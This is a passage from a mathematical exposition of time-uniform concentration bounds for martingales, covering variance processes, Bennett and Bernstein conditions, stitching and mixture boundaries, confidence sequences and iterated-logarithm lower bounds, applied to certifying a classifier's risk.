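*Exponential inequalities for self-normalized martingales with applications* (Bercu and Touati, 2008) shows that the exponential process with the realised variance is a supermartingale for every λ > 0 if the increments are heavy on left. A mean-zero variable is heavy on left if, for every a > 0, its mean is at most zero after values above a are replaced by a and values below −a by −a. A centred 0/1 variable is heavy on left when its probability of being 1 is below 1/2. Here that variable is 1 for a correct answer, which has probability 1 − R, so the condition holds when R > 1/2. For 0/1 loss, the process with the conditional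 variance is a supermartingale at every λ > 0 exactly when R ≤ 1/2, and the process with the realised variance is one exactly when R ≥ 1/2. The two processes are the same at R = 1/2, since ξ_t² is always 1/4. Because the learner's risk is unknown, a bound on it needs a variance process that works both above and below 1/2.

### A combination that needs only a finite variance

Suppose V_t gives weight a to the realised variance and weight 1 − a to the conditional variance. The term of order λ³ in the expected factor is then λ³E[ξ_t³](1/6 − a/2), which vanishes at a = 1/3. This suggests

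V_t = (realised variance + 2 × conditional variance)/3.

It passes the test for every λ and every martingale whose increments have finite variance. The proof starts from the inequality

exp(x − x²/6) ≤ 1 + x + x²/3 for all real x.

To check it, take logarithms. The right side is always positive, and the difference ln(1 + x + x²/3) − x + x²/6 has derivative x³/(9(1 + x + x²/3)). The difference thus falls until x = 0, where it is zero, and rises afterwards. Now put x = λξ_t and take expectations given the past. The linear term disappears because ξ_t has mean zero, so

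E[exp(λξ_t − λ²ξ_t²/6) | F_{t−1}] ≤ 1 + λ²σ_t²/3 ≤ exp(λ²σ_t²/3).

Moving the right-hand side into the exponent gives the one-step test with v_t = (ξ_t² + 2σ_t²)/3.

The table gives the expected one-step factor for the two classifiers. Values above 1 fail the test.

| λ | Variance process | Error rate 0.1 | Error rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | conditional | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| 3 | realised | 1.16 | 0.68 |
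| 3 | combined | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 10 | conditional | 0.03 | 9.01 |
| 10 | realised | 1.48 | 0.20 |
| 10 | combined | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The literature sometimes blurs who proved what. Bercu and Touati's 2008 paper establishes the test for the plain sum of the realised and conditional variances, which on average is twice as large as it needs to be. The weights 1/3 and 2/3 come from a paper that Delyon published in 2009, and Howard and colleagues credit him with them. So do Bercu and Touati (2018), in *New insights on concentration inequalities for self-normalized martingales* (a different Touati), who extend the result to a whole family of weights. For any a > 1/8, a times the realised variance plus b times the conditional variance passes if

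b = 2a(1 − 2a + 2√(a(a + 1)))/(8a − 1).

With equal weights this gives a = b = 9/16, which add up to 1.125, compared with 2 in the 2008 result. The weights add up to 1 only at a = 1/3, where the skewness term cancels. Other weights are useful when one of the two variances is much smaller than the other.

Another version treats upward and downward steps differently. For x ≥ 0, exp(x − x²/2) ≤ 1 + x, and for x < 0, exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2. So for λ > 0, a valid V_t is the sum of the observed squares of the upward steps and the conditional expectations of the squares of the downward steps. Howard and colleagues print this process with an extra factor of 1/2, which makes it too small. With that factor, fair steps of ±1/2 and λ = 1 give an expected one-step factor of 1.04, above the maximum of 1 for a supermartingale.

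### Nonnegative losses

When losses are nonnegative, a learner can avoid the combination altogether. For x ≥ 0, e^−x ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. Setting x = λℓ, where ℓ is the loss on the next example, and taking expectations gives

E[e^−λℓ] ≤ 1 − λR + λ²E[ℓ²]/2 ≤ exp(−λR + λ²E[ℓ²]/2).

Since ξ_t = R − ℓ, this is the one-step test for λ > 0 with v_t = E[ℓ²], the uncentred second moment. This moment exceeds the variance by R², which is small when the risk is low.

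The argument does not require the loss to be bounded above. Because the loss is nonnegative, ξ_t never exceeds R, so a rare, very large loss can only make M_t fall. Such losses matter to an upper bound on the risk only because a sample may not contain any of them, and the second moment accounts for that. A lower bound on the risk would require λ < 0, for which the exponential moment of a heavy-tailed loss can be infinite.

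Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses through Supermartingales*, reach uncentred moments by a longer route. They start from the sum of the realised and conditional variances, which at each example is

(R − ℓ)² + E[(R − ℓ)²] = ℓ² + E[ℓ²] − 2Rℓ.

The last term is never positive, so dropping it leaves the observed square plus its expectation. Their risk bound therefore includes a term for the observed squared losses that the direct argument does not need.

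### Continuous paths

A martingale in continuous time whose path has no jumps also passes with its conditional variance and λ²/2, whatever its distribution. Brownian motion, for which V_t = t, is the standard example. Itô's formula, the chain rule for such processes, gives

dX_t = λX_t dM_t + (λ²/2)X_t dV_t − (λ²/2)X_t dV_t = λX_t dM_t.

The second term, from the curvature of the exponential, cancels the third, from subtracting λ²V_t/2. X_t is then a local martingale, meaning that it becomes a martingale when stopped at suitable times, which can be arbitrarily late. Because X_t is nonnegative, it is a supermartingale by Fatou's lemma.

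Without jumps, skewness has no effect, because over a short interval the cube of the increment is negligible compared with its square. The realised and conditional variances also coincide. The line-crossing bound becomes exact because a continuous X_t cannot jump past its threshold, so the probability that Brownian motion ever reaches the line a + bt is exactly exp(−2ab).

### Where λ²/2 must give way

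The conditional variance fails at error rate 0.9 because λ²/2 does not grow fast enough to cover a rare upward jump. The learner can keep V_t, replace λ²/2 with a larger function ψ(λ), and check whether E[exp(λξ_t − ψ(λ)v_t) | F_{t−1}] ≤ 1.

Bennett's choice, which also underlies Freedman's inequality, is ψ(λ) = e^λ − λ − 1. It requires only that ξ_t ≤ 1. The ratio (e^x − 1 − x)/x² increases with x, so for λ > 0 and ξ_t ≤ 1

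exp(λξ_t) ≤ 1 + λξ_t + (e^λ − λ − 1)ξ_t².

The expectation is at most 1 + ψ(λ)σ_t², which is at most exp(ψ(λ)σ_t²). At λ = 3 and error rate 0.9, replacing λ²/2 with Bennett's function ψ(λ) lowers the expected factor from 1.44 to 0.51. The larger penalty matters little at small λ, since ψ(λ) exceeds λ²/2 by only 7% at λ = 0.2, but it is 3.6 times as large at λ = 3.

For λ ≤ 1 the same ratio is at most e − 2, so (e − 2)λ² can replace e^λ − λ − 1. This gives the supermartingale

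exp(λM_t − (e − 2)λ²V_t), 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1,

with the conditional variance. Since e − 2 is about 0.718, the learner pays 44% more than with λ²/2 in return for a simple formula. Balsubramani (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Iterated Logarithm Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, proves a version in which the increments may be as large as e² in size and |λ| is at most 1/e², so that λξ_t is again at most 1. Haddouche and Guedj describe earlier work on bounded martingales as if λ²/2 were sufficient for small λ. It is not. At λ = 1 and error rate 0.9, the expected factor is 1.014 with λ²/2 and 0.994 with e − 2.

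Bernstein's condition allows unbounded increments. It limits the growth of the higher moments, requiring that for some c > 0

|E[ξ_t^k | F_{t−1}]| ≤ ½ k! c^(k−2) σ_t² for every k ≥ 2.

Substituting these limits into the power series of exp(λξ_t) leaves a geometric series, and the sum is 1 + σ_t²λ²/(2(1 − cλ)). The test therefore holds with ψ(λ) = λ²/(2(1 − cλ)) for 0 ≤ λ < 1/c. As λ approaches 1/c, ψ(λ) goes to infinity, because an exponentially distributed variable has no finite exponential moment beyond a certain λ. Bernstein's function with c = 1/3 is at least as large as Bennett's and is easier to invert, so proofs often use it even for bounded increments.

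The realised variance has a remedy of the same kind. Its weakness is a large drop that has not happened yet, so it needs a limit on how far M_t can fall in one step. If ξ_t ≥ −1 and 0 ≤ λ < 1, then

exp(λξ_t − ψ(λ)ξ_t²) ≤ 1 + λξ_t, with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

This inequality holds because (ln(1 + y) − y)/y² increases with y and λξ_t is at least −λ. Its right-hand side has mean 1, so the process that uses the realised variance is a supermartingale. *Bernstein type inequalities for self-normalized martingales with applications* (2018) gives further bounds for increments that are bounded below. The restriction λ < 1 excludes λ = 10, the value at which the good classifier's process exploded.

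### Sub-ψ processes and e-processes

Howard and colleagues collect all these cases under one definition. A process S_t is sub-ψ with variance process V_t if, for each λ in the range [0, λ_max) on which ψ is defined, there is a supermartingale L_t(λ) that starts at 1 or less and satisfies

exp(λS_t − ψ(λ)V_t) ≤ L_t(λ) for all t.

Whether a deviation process S_t is sub-ψ depends on the variance process V_t paired with it. For example, M_t at error rate 0.9 is sub-ψ for ψ(λ) = λ²/2 with the realised variance but not with the conditional variance. If the one-step test holds, the exponential process can itself serve as L_t(λ). Replacing ψ or V_t with something larger preserves the sub-ψ property. Howard and colleagues also prove that any twice-differentiable ψ with ψ(0) = ψ′(0) = 0 lies below a constant multiple of Bernstein's function for some c, so Bernstein's form covers every such case, though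 with worse constants.

The exponential process only has to stay below a supermartingale, and sometimes that is all one can prove. For a sum of random symmetric d × d matrices, the exponential process of the largest eigenvalue need not be a supermartingale, but it stays below one that adds up a contribution from every eigenvalue and starts at d. The bound on the failure probability is then d times as large.

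A nonnegative process E_t that never exceeds some nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1 or less is an e-process. By optional stopping, E[E_τ] ≤ 1 at every stopping time τ, and Ville's inequality also applies to E_t. Conversely, if a nonnegative process E_t satisfies E[E_τ] ≤ 1 at every stopping time, then the largest expected value obtainable by stopping at time t or later, given the history up to t, is a supermartingale that starts at 1 or less and never falls below E_t. An e-process can rise predictably, so it need not be a supermartingale. For example, a process that alternates between 1/2 and 1 doubles at every other step but never exceeds the constant 1.

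E-processes arise when we test many values of the risk together. Suppose we want to show that a learner's risk R is below 20%. For each candidate value c, let X_t(c) be the exponential process computed as if c were the risk. We track the smallest X_t(c) over all c ≥ 0.2. If R is at least 0.2, this minimum is at most X_t(R), which is a supermartingale. The minimum is therefore an e-process for every distribution with R ≥ 0.2, whether or not it is itself a supermartingale. If it reaches 20, we can conclude at the 5% level that the risk is below 20%.

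### Which variance processes a learner can compute

Hoeffding's V_t = t/4 can be computed without knowing the risk R. Computing the conditional variance, as in Freedman's bound, requires knowing R, and so does computing the realised variance, because ξ_t = R − ℓ(h, Z_t) depends on R. The combined variance depends on R through both its parts.

One way out is to drop the centring. Applying the inequality for increments with a lower limit to −ℓ instead of ξ_t gives, for losses between 0 and 1 and 0 ≤ λ < 1,

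E[exp(−λℓ − ψ(λ)ℓ²)] ≤ 1 − λR ≤ e^−λR, with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

The sum of the observed squared losses is thus a valid V_t for M_t, and the learner can calculate it exactly. Chugg and colleagues use this process for one of their bounds and stress that the bound's right-hand side contains no unknown expectation.

The other way is to solve for the risk. The process X_t(R), computed with the true risk, stays below 1/δ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. At each time the learner can therefore discard every candidate c for which X_t(c) ≥ 1/δ, and with that probability it never discards the true risk. Freedman's inequality becomes usable in this way. For the uncentred second moment and losses between 0 and 1, E[ℓ²] ≤ R, and the solution has a closed form for λ < 2:

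R ≤ (r_t + ln(1/δ)/(λt)) / (1 − λ/2).

The table compares the limits these time-uniform bounds give for a classifier that makes 100 errors on 1,000 examples, with δ = 5% and λ = 0.2 fixed in advance.

| V_t | ψ(λ) | Does V_t depend on R? | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| t/4 | λ²/2 | no | 14.0% |
| conditional variance | (e − 2)λ² | yes | 13.1% |
| uncentred second moment | λ²/2 | yes | 12.8% |
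| conditional variance | e^λ − λ − 1 | yes | 12.7% |
| observed squared losses | −ln(1 − λ) − λ | no | 12.7% |
| realised variance | −ln(1 − λ) − λ | yes | 12.5% |
| combined variance | λ²/2 | yes | 12.5% |

For 0/1 loss the learner can even do without an approximation, because E[exp(λξ_t)] is a known function of R. Dividing exp(λM_t) by the t-th power of this expectation gives an exact martingale, and solving for the risk gives

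R ≤ (1 − exp(−λr_t − ln(1/δ)/t)) / (1 − e^−λ),

which is also 12.5% here. The formula remains valid for any loss between 0 and 1, because e^−λℓ is convex in ℓ and so lies below the straight line between its values at 0 and 1.

Careless substitutions can lose much of the gain. Bercu and Touati's 2018 paper applies the combined variance to the average risk R of a sequence of hypotheses, replacing every observed squared loss with 1 and the unknown second moment with R. With the weights 1/3 and 2/3, V_t becomes (1 + 2R)t/3, so the bound is looser at any risk than Hoeffding's, which uses V_t = t/4. The paper's bound still improves on an older one that in effect used V_t = t.

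Using the sample variance, V_t = t·r_t(1 − r_t), and keeping λ²/2 is more dangerous. This V_t is zero until the first error, so at error rate 0.1 and λ = 10, X_t passes 20 if the first three answers are all correct, which has probability 73%. The sum of observed squared losses is also zero until the first error, but its ψ requires λ < 1. Even at λ = 0.999, the process reaches 20 without an error only if the first 30 answers are all correct, which has probability 4.2%.

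If the loss has no upper limit, the learner cannot determine V_t from the data alone. A loss that has been zero on every example so far may still take a huge value with tiny probability, and no sample rules this out. The learner therefore has to assume an upper limit on E[ℓ²], and the risk bound is guaranteed only if that assumption is true.

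## Choosing the scale λ after seeing the data

Let M_t be a deviation process for which X_t(λ) = exp(λM_t − λ²V_t/2) is a supermartingale for every λ > 0. Each λ gives a line that M_t crosses with probability at most δ, but that line is tight only near one value of V_t. A learner that decides when to stop after seeing the data would also like to choose λ then. The simplest example is a walk with fair ±1 steps, where V_t = t and X_t(λ) is also a supermartingale for negative λ.

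### The best scale depends on the outcome

The exponent λM_t − λ²V_t/2 is largest at λ = M_t/V_t, where X_t(λ) equals exp(M_t²/(2V_t)). Since M_t is typically of order √V_t, the best λ is of order 1/√V_t, which shrinks as data accumulate. Its exact value depends on M_t, so it isn't known before time t.

If the learner treated the peak value G_t = exp(M_t²/(2V_t)) as a supermartingale anyway, Ville's inequality would give |M_t| ≤ √(2V_t ln(1/δ)) at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. But the ±1 walk crosses this curve of fixed-time bounds with probability 1. For the walk, G_t violates the supermartingale condition at the first step. G_0 is 1 and M_1 is either +1 or −1, so G_1 is e^(1/2) ≈ 1.65 whichever way the coin lands. The mean of G_t then grows roughly like 1.35·t^(1/4) and is about 13 at t = 10,000. Allowing only λ ≥ 0 lowers the mean of G_1 to 1.32, which is still too high. Each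 X_t(λ) has mean at most 1 when λ is fixed, but the λ that maximizes it depends on the path, so the mean of the maximum can exceed 1.

The learner may choose a new λ_i before each example, using only the earlier examples. Howard and colleagues trace this idea to work by Robbins and Siegmund in the 1970s. Because the past determines λ_i, the process exp(Σλ_iξ_i − Σλ_i²v_i/2) is a supermartingale. It bounds the weighted sum Σλ_iξ_i instead of M_t, so the resulting risk bound is centred on a weighted average of the losses. To bound M_t itself, the learner has to fix a collection of scales in advance.

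### A grid of scales and a union bound

Suppose the learner draws three lines, tuned to t = 25, 100 and 10,000, and gives each a failure probability of δ/3. By Ville's inequality, the walk stays below any one line forever with probability at least 1 − δ/3. It therefore stays below all three forever with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner can use the lowest line at any time. At δ = 5% the bounds at the three chosen times are 14.3, 28.6 and 286, each 17% above the fixed-time bound. The grid is too coarse to keep the bound this tight between those times. At t = 1,000 the lowest line is at 157, twice the fixed-time bound of 77. Beyond 10,000 the bound grows linearly again.

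Covering every sample size takes infinitely many lines whose failure probabilities add up to δ. Howard and colleagues call their construction stitching. It divides the range of V_t into epochs of geometrically growing length. With epochs that double, epoch k is the period when 2^k ≤ V_t < 2^(k+1), for k = 0, 1, 2, …. Let its line have failure probability

δ_k = δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

These add up to δ. Tune the line to the geometric middle of the epoch by setting λ_k = √(2 ln(1/δ_k) / 2^(k+1/2)). Within the epoch V_t is never more than a factor √2 from the middle, and there the line lies at most 1.5% above the fixed-time curve for δ_k. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

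M_t ≤ 1.015 · √(2V_t ln((k + 1)(k + 2)/δ)), where k = ⌊log₂ V_t⌋, whenever V_t ≥ 1.

The epoch number k grows like ln V_t, so ln((k + 1)(k + 2)) grows like 2 ln ln V_t. The bound therefore grows at the iterated-logarithm rate √(V_t ln ln V_t). At t = 10,000 the walk is in epoch 13 and the factor (k + 1)(k + 2) is 210. The corresponding factor in the union bound over sample sizes is t(t + 1), about 100 million.

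The probability that the bound fails once V_t has reached 2^K is at most δ/(K + 1), the sum of the failure probabilities of epoch K and all later epochs. This tends to zero as K grows, so with probability 1 the bound fails only finitely often. By shortening the epochs and letting the failure probabilities shrink more slowly, Howard and colleagues recover the upper half of the law of the iterated logarithm, with its constant √2, for a wide class of martingales.

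The shorter epochs and slower weights have a price at moderate sample sizes, because the constant under the square root increases. As a compromise, Howard and colleagues use doubling epochs with weights proportional to (k + 1)^(−1.4), which for the ±1 walk gives

M_t ≤ 1.7 · √(t (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ))) for all t ≥ 1.

Splitting time into epochs is a much older idea, and the standard proof of the law of the iterated logarithm uses it. Earlier finite-time versions were looser, in some cases because they used a flat boundary over each epoch where a sloping line would be tighter. Howard and colleagues compare published bounds at a failure probability of 2.5% and give all but one of them the leading constant 1.7. The additive constant under the root is then 3.8 for stitching, 4.5 for a 1967 bound by Darling and Robbins, and 6.2 for a 2016 bound by Zhao and colleagues, which uses flat boundaries.

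### Averaging with normal weights

The union bound is still loose, because M_t tends to cross neighbouring lines together. We can instead apply Ville's inequality to the weighted average Z_t = Σ w_k X_t(λ_k), where the weights w_k are positive and add up to 1. Z_t is at least as large as each of its terms, so it reaches 1/δ whenever M_t crosses any line with failure probability δw_k. The resulting bound is therefore at least as tight as the union bound over the same lines.

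The average can also run over a continuum of scales with a density f(λ). All the terms are nonnegative, so the conditional expectation moves inside the integral:

E[∫ X_t(λ) f(λ) dλ | F_{t−1}] = ∫ E[X_t(λ) | F_{t−1}] f(λ) dλ ≤ ∫ X_{t−1}(λ) f(λ) dλ.

The mixture is a supermartingale, provided that f does not depend on the data. Ville used a mixture for coin tosses in 1939. *Self-normalized processes* credits Robbins and Siegmund with introducing the method for Brownian motion in 1970. *Pseudo-maximization and self-normalized processes* (de la Peña, Klass and Lai, 2007) calls the method "pseudo-maximization" because it replaces the forbidden maximum over λ with an average.

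Robbins's choice for f was a normal density with mean zero and variance β, which includes negative λ. The mixture is

Z_t = (2πβ)^(−1/2) ∫ exp(λM_t − λ²V_t/2 − λ²/(2β)) dλ.

Write a = V_t + 1/β and complete the square:

λM_t − aλ²/2 = M_t²/(2a) − (a/2)(λ − M_t/a)².

The first term does not depend on λ, and the integral of exp(−(a/2)(λ − M_t/a)²) is √(2π/a). Since βa = 1 + βV_t,

Z_t = (1 + βV_t)^(−1/2) · exp(βM_t² / (2(1 + βV_t))).

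Z_t starts at 1, so with probability at least 1 − δ it stays below 1/δ forever. Taking logarithms and solving for M_t gives

|M_t| < √( (2(1 + βV_t)/β) · ln(√(1 + βV_t)/δ) ) for all t at once.

When βV_t is large, the exponent in Z_t is nearly M_t²/(2V_t), the exponent at the best λ in hindsight. Z_t is smaller than X_t at that λ mainly because of the factor (1 + βV_t)^(−1/2). This factor appears because X_t(λ), as a function of λ, is a bell curve centred at M_t/V_t with standard deviation 1/√V_t. The curve narrows as V_t grows, so the share of the normal weights under it shrinks like 1/√(βV_t).

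Balsubramani (2026), in *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm*, states this cost as an exact identity. Multiply f(λ) by X_t(λ) and rescale the result to a probability density f_t. Then

ln Z_t = (mean of λM_t − λ²V_t/2 under f_t) − KL(f_t‖f),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(f_t‖f) is the mean of ln(f_t/f) under f_t and measures how far the weights have moved. With β = 0.1 the boundary for the walk at t = 100 is 30.4. On that boundary f_t is normal with mean 0.276 and standard deviation 0.095, the mean exponent is 4.12 and the divergence is 1.13. They differ by 3.00, which is ln 20. PAC-Bayes bounds rest on the same identity, with hypotheses in place of scales.

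The learner still has to choose β, but a poor choice loosens the boundary only a little. Howard and colleagues calculate where the boundary is lowest relative to √V_t. At δ = 5% this is V_t = 8.2/β, so β = 0.1 suits a walk of about 82 steps. There the boundary is at 3.0 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for a two-sided Hoeffding bound at a single time. After a hundred times as many steps it is at 3.6 standard deviations, whereas a single line at a hundred times its chosen V_t is five times as high as the fixed-time bound.

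The normal weights need X_t(λ) to be a supermartingale for negative λ too. This holds for Hoeffding's V_t = t/4 and for the combined variance, but several other conditions work only for λ > 0. The learner can then keep the positive half of the normal density and double it. Howard and colleagues show that the resulting one-sided bound is at most

M_t ≤ √( 2(V_t + 1/β) · ln(1 + √(1 + βV_t)/(2δ)) ).

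For increments bounded below, which need λ < 1 and a larger ψ, a mixture with gamma weights has a closed form. In other cases, the learner can sum numerically over a fine geometric grid of λ values.

### Weights that favour small scales

The normal mixture grows like √(V_t ln V_t), which is faster than the iterated-logarithm rate. The normal density is flat near zero, so very small scales receive very little weight. Balsubramani (2014), in *Sharp finite-time iterated-logarithm martingale concentration*, draws λ at random from the density

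f(λ) = 1 / (|λ| ln²(1/|λ|)) for 0 < |λ| ≤ e^(−2).

For positive λ the antiderivative is 1/ln(1/λ), so each half has weight 1/2. Scales between e^(−j−1) and e^(−j) have weight 1/j − 1/(j + 1) = 1/(j(j + 1)), the same pattern as the failure probabilities of the epochs in stitching. At time t the relevant scale is near 1/√t, so j ≈ ½ ln t. This weighting reduces the exponent by about ln j², or 2 ln ln t, whereas the flat density reduces it by ½ ln t.

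This mixture has no closed form, so the proof bounds it from below. Set κ = 1/√3 and consider only the scales between (1 − κ)|M_t|/t and (1 + κ)|M_t|/t, with the sign of M_t. Everywhere in this window X_t(λ) is at least exp(M_t²/(3t)). The weight of the window is the difference between two values of 1/ln(1/λ), which is at least 1.32/ln²(2.37t/|M_t|). Therefore

Z_t ≥ 1.32 · exp(M_t²/(3t)) / ln²(2.37t/|M_t|).

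The window must lie inside the range of f, which requires |M_t| ≤ λ_0t with λ_0 = e^(−2)/(1 + κ) = 0.086. The argument therefore needs two stopping times. The proof below is a slightly shortened version of Balsubramani's.

Let t_0 = 2 ln(4/δ)/λ_0², and let σ be the first time t ≥ t_0 at which |M_t| > λ_0t. The average of X_t(λ_0) and X_t(−λ_0) is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is at least ½ exp(λ_0|M_t| − λ_0²t/2). If σ is finite, then at time σ this lower bound exceeds ½ exp(λ_0²t_0/2) = 2/δ. By optional stopping, σ is finite with probability at most δ/2.

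Now let τ be the first time from t_0 on when |M_t| ≤ λ_0t and yet

|M_t| > √( 3t (2 ln ln(5t/(2|M_t|)) + ln(2/δ)) ).

Substituting this into the lower bound on the mixture gives Z_τ > 2/δ. Since E[Z_τ] ≤ 1, τ is finite with probability at most δ/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, neither time is finite, and the walk stays within the iterated-logarithm bound from t_0 on.

The time t_0 is 272 ln(4/δ), or 1,191 steps at δ = 5%. The paper gives 173 ln(4/δ) because it does not square the factor 1 + κ in 1/λ_0. For times before t_0, Balsubramani gives a constant bound of 23.3 ln(2/δ). At δ = 5% this bound is 86, which the walk cannot reach in fewer than 86 steps.

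The leading constant is √6, compared with √2 in the law of the iterated logarithm. Balsubramani reaches √2 by estimating the integral more carefully and using weights with further iterated logarithms. The proof uses only |λ| ≤ e^(−2), so it also covers martingales whose exponential process is a supermartingale only for λ in that range. For example, if the steps have size at most e², t is replaced by 2(e − 2) times the total conditional variance.

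### The bounds on a ±1 walk

The table gives bounds on the walk at δ = 5%. A one-sided bound limits M_t from above, and a two-sided bound limits |M_t|.

| Bound | Sides | t = 25 | t = 100 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time, valid at this t only | one | 12.2 | 24.5 | 245 |
| Single line, tuned to t = 100 | one | 15.3 | 24.5 | 1,236 |
| Union bound over sample sizes | one | 21.8 | 49.4 | 654 |
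| Stitching, weights 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) | one | 17.9 | 37.5 | 410 |
| Stitching, formula with constant 1.7 | one | 18.4 | 38.1 | 404 |
| Half-normal mixture, β = 0.1 | one | 14.3 | 27.8 | 340 |
| Normal mixture, β = 0.1 | two | 15.9 | 30.4 | 359 |
| Balsubramani's 2014 bound | two | | | 441 |

The mixture bounds deviations in both directions, a stronger guarantee than the one-sided fixed-time bound in the first row. A two-sided fixed-time bound would be 13.6, 27.2 and 272.

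Both mixtures are tighter than both stitched bounds at all three times, even though they grow faster. The stitched formula with constant 1.7 becomes tighter than the half-normal mixture only after about 4.8 million steps. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that all these bounds have the same total failure probability, so a bound that is tighter late has to be looser early. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) calls the iterated-logarithm rate "mostly of theoretical interest". Howard and colleagues also prefer mixtures in practice, and observe that the longest feasible experiment is rarely more than a hundred times as long as the shortest.

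### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals, one for each sample size, such that with probability at least 1 − δ all of them contain the true value. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. Every two-sided bound in the table gives a confidence sequence, and a one-sided bound gives a sequence of upper limits.

For 0/1 loss, V_t = t/4, and dividing the bound by t gives the margin on the risk. A half-normal mixture tuned to 1,000 examples has a margin of 17.9 percentage points at 100 examples, 4.4 at 1,000, 1.5 at 10,000 and 0.53 at 100,000. A single line tuned to the same sample size is slightly tighter at 1,000 examples, with a margin of 3.9 points, but its margin never falls below 1.9 points.

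This floor matters for a filter that is barely better than guessing. If the filter's risk is 49%, the line will typically never certify that it beats guessing. The mixture does so at around 25,000 examples, when its margin falls below one percentage point. Because this margin shrinks to zero, the learner eventually certifies any filter with risk below 1/2, with probability 1, which makes this a test of power one.

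When the risk is low, the learner can mix over λ in the exact martingale for 0/1 loss. For a candidate risk c and a smaller error rate q, each error multiplies the process by q/c and each correct answer by (1 − q)/(1 − c). If the risk is c, the expected factor is q + (1 − q) = 1. Each q corresponds to one λ, so averaging the process uniformly over q between 0 and c gives a mixture like Ville's. The learner discards c once the average reaches 20. After 100 errors in 1,000 examples, the upper limit on the risk is 13.2%. The same martingale with λ fixed at 0.2 gives 12.5%, but 0.2 happens to be close to the best value for this sample size and error rate.

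Howard and colleagues prove that a one-sided mixture bound built on λ²/2 cannot be uniformly improved without further assumptions. For the ±1 walk, the probability that M_t ever crosses the exact boundary of the half-normal mixture tends to δ as β goes to zero, so this mixture uses almost all of δ when β is small. Howard and colleagues also simulated 1,000 runs of 100,000 observations each, with every mixture tuned to 500, but they plotted the crossing rates without printing the numbers.

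All the time-uniform methods kept their error below the nominal 5% on fair coin flips. With a coin that lands heads 1% of the time, a normal mixture that used the estimated variance as V_t excluded the true mean too often. The normal mixture with Hoeffding's variance was valid but far too wide. A mixture with gamma weights, which used the observed squared deviations and the matching ψ, was valid and nearly as narrow as the normal mixture with estimated variance.

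### Why the iterated logarithm cannot go

The law of the iterated logarithm already rules out any boundary for the ±1 walk below (1 − ε)√(2t ln ln t), since the walk exceeds it infinitely often, but this result is asymptotic. Balsubramani's 2014 paper adds a lower bound at finite times. For small δ and a long enough horizon T, the walk crosses a boundary of the same form as the upper bound, with a leading constant one third as large, before T with probability at least δ. The result requires δ below 1/1,458 and a T with more than 2,500 digits, so it confirms how the bound depends on t and δ but doesn't apply to any real sample size.

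For mixtures, the exact limit follows from the bell-curve calculation. To hold a boundary √(2t·h(t)), a mixture needs a density at the scale √(2h(t)/t) that is proportional to √t·e^(−h(t)). With h(t) = ½ ln t this density is constant, which is why the normal mixture grows like √(t ln t). The total weight is finite only if

∫ √h(t) · e^(−h(t)) dt/t < ∞.

If h(t) = ln ln t + c ln ln ln t, substituting u = ln ln t makes the integral behave like ∫ u^(1/2 − c) du, which is finite exactly when c > 3/2. Balsubramani identifies this condition with the classical integral test of Erdős and Kolmogorov, which determines whether the walk crosses a boundary infinitely often. So no other method can do better in the ln ln ln t term either.

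The 2026 paper also derives the 2014 density from a game. The learner spreads weight over the scales up to e^(−2), an opponent picks a scale λ, and the learner's payoff is the weight below λ times ln(1/λ). The 2014 density is the only one with the same payoff, 2, at every scale. But other densities also guarantee the learner a payoff of at least 2, so the paper goes too far in calling the 2014 density "forced rather than chosen". One example puts weight 4/ln(1/λ) below each λ up to e^(−4), and none above e^(−4).

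These arguments all concern M_t, and a learner might hope to estimate the risk by some cleverer statistic than the empirical risk. Duchi and Haque (2024), in *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation*, rule this out. They encode an infinite string of bits v_1, v_2, … in the unknown parameter, here the risk:

R = R_0 + 2r Σ_i v_i 3^(−i).

Two strings that first differ at bit k give risks at least r·3^(−k) apart. A learner whose error is less than r·3^(−k)/2 can therefore recover the first k bits. Strings that agree up to bit k − 1 give risks within a constant times 3^(−k) of each other, and the divergence between their distributions of one example is at most a constant times 9^(−k). With n_k examples, the learner therefore misreads bit k with probability at least ¼ exp(−C·n_k·9^(−k)) on average, for some constant C.

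A time-uniform guarantee requires all the bits to be right at once with probability 1 − δ, so their error probabilities must have a finite sum. The kth probability is therefore below 1/k for infinitely many k. For those k, reaching an error of order 3^(−k) takes n_k examples, where n_k is at least of order 9^k ln k. Since ln k is about ln ln n_k, the error at n examples is at least of order √(ln ln n / n) for infinitely many n.

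Farrell proved this for exponential families in 1964. He showed that the best estimator in these families thresholds a single statistic, then applied the law of the iterated logarithm to that statistic. Duchi and Haque's argument requires only that the divergence between nearby distributions grows like the squared distance between their parameters, which holds for 0/1 loss as long as the risk stays away from 0 and 1.

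## Averaging over hypotheses with a distribution fixed in advance

The bounds so far apply to one hypothesis that the learner fixed before seeing any data. A learner may instead hold a distribution ρ over many hypotheses. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, work with a randomised classifier, which draws a new hypothesis from ρ for each prediction. For example, an email service with 1,000 filters could pick one at random for every message. The classifier's error probability is the average risk E_ρ[R(h)], and the averaged deviation process E_ρ[M_t] is t times the gap between the average risk and the average empirical risk.

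To bound the average risk at all sample sizes, the learner would like to apply Ville's inequality to

X_t(ρ) = exp(λE_ρ[M_t] − λ²E_ρ[V_t]/2).

Suppose that X_t(h) = exp(λM_t(h) − λ²V_t(h)/2) is a supermartingale for each hypothesis h. In a paper on PAC-Bayes bounds for martingale mixtures, Balsubramani considers a process of this form averaged over hypotheses with a distribution ρ, and remarks that the supermartingale property is "not generally true". The property holds if the learner fixes ρ before seeing the data, and the proof is short.

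### The proof by Jensen's inequality

Let y_t(h) = λξ_t(h) − λ²v_t(h)/2 be the amount that example t adds to the exponent for hypothesis h. The averaged process then satisfies

X_t(ρ) = X_{t−1}(ρ) · exp(E_ρ[y_t(h)]).

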